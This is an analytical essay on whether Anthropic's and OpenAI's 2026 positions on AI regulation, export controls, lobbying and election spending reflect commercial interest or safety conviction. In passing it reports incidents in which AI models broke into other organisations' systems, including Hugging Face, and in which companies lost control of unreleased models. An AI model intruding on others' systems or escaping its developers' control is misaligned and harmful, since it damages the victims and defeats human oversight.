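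Anthropic's position also fits its stated fears. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so a company worried about biological weapons would be wary of powerful open models even if it had no commercial interest in restricting them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that greater scrutiny of open models could be regulatory capture. Commercial interest and concern about safety are both plausible explanations for Anthropic's position.

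Anthropic's position on Chinese open-weight models is better evidence. US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using these models, which would probably have sent some of those businesses to Anthropic. Amodei opposed the ban in a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter. He argued that it wouldn't stop criminals or the Chinese military, and conceded that it would "protect US AI companies from competition". He wanted compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities.

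Anthropic's opposition to the ban is only modest evidence that its position went beyond commercial interest. A ban would have angered many researchers and software companies, including Anthropic's own customers, and two of the measures Amodei preferred, keeping advanced chips from China and stopping large-scale distillation, would hurt the same Chinese developers. Anthropic had a direct stake in stopping distillation. The month before, it had told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack on its models, Quartz (2026) reported.

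OpenAI's position was less clear. On 22 July, Axios described it as joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models. Two days later it was among the companies Huang had recruited to back the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson had already said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", and in September Lehane argued that safety rules for the frontier shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI sells closed models and gives away open ones, so it has good commercial reasons to support both kinds.

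### Chip export controls

Commercial interest predicts positions on chips even better. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to tighten export controls on advanced chips. A week later OpenAI asked for rules that would keep restricting China but make it easier to sell American AI to friendly countries, where OpenAI hoped to find customers and build data centers. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing around the world, had just written that a Biden-era rule capping chip exports to about 150 countries "goes beyond what's needed", as Jones reported. Nvidia had the most obvious reason to resist export controls, because it sells the chips.

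Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and export controls leave its Chinese competitors with less computing power for training. If a Chinese developer needs 50,000 advanced chips to train a rival model and can get only 20,000, training takes two and a half times as long. The controls help Anthropic commercially and also serve Amodei's stated aim of preventing authoritarian governments from gaining a permanent military advantage, so the request alone isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

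Later events help slightly in distinguishing conviction from commercial interest. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gave Anthropic a reason to be quieter about Nvidia's sales to China. In July 2026 Amodei was still arguing that the United States shouldn't sell powerful chips there and should crack down on smuggling. He may have thought weaker Chinese rivals would help Anthropic more than Nvidia's goodwill would, but it seems at least as likely that he believed what he was saying.

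### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying spending may be better evidence of what a company wants than its policy papers are. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. These three published much less about AI emergencies than Anthropic and OpenAI did, so the published record may be least complete for the most influential companies.

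Anthropic and OpenAI were still small lobbyists by comparison, but their spending was growing quickly. Anthropic reported $1.6 million in federal lobbying for the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the figures rose to $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter. That put Anthropic ahead of Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

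These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including data centers, copyright and government contracts. They show how much the companies spent on lobbying but not what their lobbyists asked for.

Election spending has a clearer direction. The two main networks of AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Anthropic supported Public First, which favors regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing a single candidate in New York, Alex Bores (summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

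Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. Lehane lists the act among the state laws OpenAI has supported, yet people closely connected to OpenAI were paying to keep Bores out of Congress. OpenAI wasn't the donor, and its investors own shares in many other companies that might oppose regulation. Still, the $21.3 million is nearly seven times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter. OpenAI's published policy is therefore a poor guide to what everyone with a stake in the company wanted.

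Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that doing so broke disclosure rules. Anthropic's donations were at least consistent with its published requests, but they could also benefit the company commercially if the resulting rules cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

The spending doesn't seem to have produced a friendlier Congress. White (2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They did win the races that were never in doubt (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to Stan (2026,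 *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a failed attempt at influence isn't capture, but it is still evidence of what the donors wanted.

### Stock listings and the critics of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while their chief executives were warning that AI was dangerous and needed regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 27 September carried by ABC News, asked what the companies had to gain and suggested that they wanted to influence the midterms, win public favor and look like cautious market leaders when they needed new capital.

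Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the leading companies were using safety to create "a wall or a moat" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled*, 2026). Smaller developers would struggle to get money and computing power if investors and suppliers such as Nvidia and Google came to see the leading companies as the safest bet.

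This could happen without any new law, so exempting start-ups from regulation wouldn't prevent it. But warning investors about your own product is a risky way to sell shares. A fund manager who hears that a model broke into another company's systems may think about how powerful it is, or about lawsuits and the government shutting it down. Companies preparing to list also have to disclose serious risks to investors, and their lawyers would rather have an executive mention a danger too early than hide it. The listings probably affected how the companies presented their warnings, but they explain the requests less well, since many were made long before.

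Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected to the companies' choice of subject, telling the AP that talk of threats to humanity draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Her criticism fits what Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting. It also fits the companies' lists of what the law should cover, neither of which includes military use or mass surveillance.

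The AP report contrasted these "unproven threats" with problems such as uncontrolled hacking incidents. By September that contrast was overstated, because the companies had also begun asking governments to regulate hacking by AI agents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

Sacks dismissed the calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He has his own interests as a venture capitalist and as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether accusations of regulatory capture are sincere when they come from people who would benefit from weaker rules.

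Asked about its motives, Anthropic told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is true, and it counts against the idea that the company invented its concern to please the stock market. But in 2024 Anthropic worked to narrow the enforcement powers in California's SB 1047, so it had not steadily supported strong rules even then. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause was real and probably expensive, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted the law to let developers make the final decision on a release.

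A coalition of 20 advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. The groups complained that companies hadn't been fully transparent about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

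Much of what the coalition proposed overlaps with what the companies wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for compulsory testing and outside review, so unless the industry's critics were misled too, those requests can't be purely a way to avoid regulation. The differences are better evidence about commercial motives. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer writes its own safety plan, and legislators could choose to bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. OpenAI wanted federal law to displace stricter state laws on the same risks. Both positions let companies keep some control that the coalition would give to the public, as self-interest would predict. There are also honest arguments for these positions, since officials may write bad technical standards and 50 sets of state rules could conflict.

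### Requests that would bind the companies themselves

Anthropic asked for several duties that a purely profit-seeking company would have left out. Developers would have to certify every year that they had followed their safety plans, and would face penalties if they materially misrepresented their compliance. An outside evaluator could see a developer's unredacted risk report and publish criticism without permission, as long as it left out confidential details. The framework's fines, and any power to block models, would apply to Anthropic too.

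OpenAI asked governments to require outside checks on internal models and to make developers notify any organization their models break into. Both requirements would also bind OpenAI. The second is particularly hard to explain as an attack on rivals, because OpenAI had just been responsible for the best-known break-in of this kind.

Supporting a law costs a company little if the law won't pass. Suppose a blocking law would cost a developer $2 billion but has only a 5% chance of passing. The expected cost of supporting it is $100 million, and the support might bring in more than that by pleasing cautious customers and helping the company recruit researchers. Many AI executives privately thought regulation had no chance of passing, so their support in Washington is somewhat weaker evidence that they wanted it.

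Support for state bills is better evidence, because states were passing them. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a frontier-safety bill in Massachusetts, according to Axios. Anthropic's version, unlike OpenAI's, required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Both companies had commercial reasons to avoid lawsuits, but only Anthropic backed a version that allowed them. By September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was listing the bill's independent audits among the measures the company supported.

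A company's actions when a promise becomes expensive are even better evidence, and Anthropic's record on this is less flattering. In February 2026 it narrowed its pledge to delay models that might pose a catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), it would now delay them only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic could therefore go ahead with such a model if it believed it was losing its lead.

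The change fits commercial interest, but it also gives a safety-minded company a good reason to ask for a law, which would make its rivals wait too. AI executives and researchers described their problem in roughly this way in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They wanted outsiders to impose limits that no company felt able to accept alone.

Some employees took the same view, even though many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. In July, the petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Willison reported that by 2 August it had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing a petition for a slowdown that may never happen also requires little sacrifice, but these employees had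 little to gain from weakening their employers' rivals.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government put pressure on an AI developer, whereas most accounts of capture describe companies controlling officials. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Raul, a Harvard Law School lecturer who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, writes in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that the administration also tried to stop every federal agency and government contractor from doing business with the company.

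Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that the designation punished it for its speech and denied it due process. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer has tracked the rulings.

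Anthropic lost government business over the refusal, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The refusal is therefore unusually good evidence that commercial interest doesn't decide everything Anthropic does. Commercial interest could still have played a part, since Anthropic also believed its models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a supplier can lose far more than a contract if its product kills the wrong people.

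Three months later, Anthropic's framework set out options for letting an agency stop dangerous models, along with optional limits on that agency's discretion. One limit would allow the agency to act only on listed violations. Another would forbid the agency to treat any developer worse "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record" or its dangerous capabilities. A company that had just had a broad national-security power used against it might well suggest such limits, but this connection is an inference because the framework doesn't mention the Pentagon. Anthropic had also raised similar worries in 2024, long before the dispute, when it objected to the powers that SB 1047 would give California's attorney general.

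Limiting the new agency's discretion would only partly solve the problem, because the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers and label one a risk. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could use those older powers instead. To prevent that, Congress would have to amend the supply-chain laws, for example by requiring the Pentagon to show evidence of sabotage or foreign control before it designates an American company a risk.

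The dispute may also have made other developers more cautious. Fortune (2026) connected it to an older worry about "industrial capture", in which a few companies working closely with governments control the most powerful AI. A developer that depends on federal contracts has a reason not to ask for rules the administration dislikes. Commercial interest can therefore keep a company quiet about a danger, and such silence is much harder to detect than a self-serving request.

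### Did the danger change, or the incentives?

OpenAI says it changed its policy because its models became more capable. In September, Lehane endorsed four California bills and wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of them before but had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". This explanation can be checked against the dates.

| Date | Events | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
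| March 2025 | The White House asks for ideas for its AI Action Plan | Voluntary testing, in exchange for relief from some state laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic has slowed the release of Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability | Compulsory evaluation, once CAISI is ready |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's models have recently broken into Hugging Face, or are about to | Endorses the weaker Massachusetts bill |
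| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI announces advances by its unreleased Astra model on ten open mathematical problems | Supports preparing tools to slow AI development |
| 9 September 2026 | Three days earlier, Pachocki calls racing ahead at all costs absurd | Compulsory national rules, notice to victims and four more state bills |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | No return to purely voluntary rules |

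OpenAI had made its largest change, from voluntary to compulsory evaluation, by June, before the break-in, so the break-in can't explain it. Growing capabilities could, since Mythos had already shown what models could do to computer networks. The laws that California and New York had passed in the meantime could also explain it, because they made a single national law more attractive to OpenAI.

New evidence explains the September position better. OpenAI's June proposal had no duty to notify victims, and the one in the September position closely fitted the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic caused a stir by disclosing their incidents about a week apart (PBS, 2026), so both also had reputations to repair.

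The four California bills are a weaker example. Lehane announced OpenAI's formal support only after the legislature had passed all four, too late to affect the votes. By then, Astra's mathematical results had been public for more than a month. The endorsements still mattered somewhat, because the governor could have vetoed the bills, as he had vetoed SB 1047.

Anthropic and OpenAI saw much the same evidence in 2026. Both sell closed models, both had incidents to explain, and both were preparing to list their shares. Yet Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and OpenAI didn't. Neither new capabilities nor the companies' shared commercial interests can explain that difference. Their leaders probably disagree about how much power a government should have over a company's decisions, and how well it would use that power.
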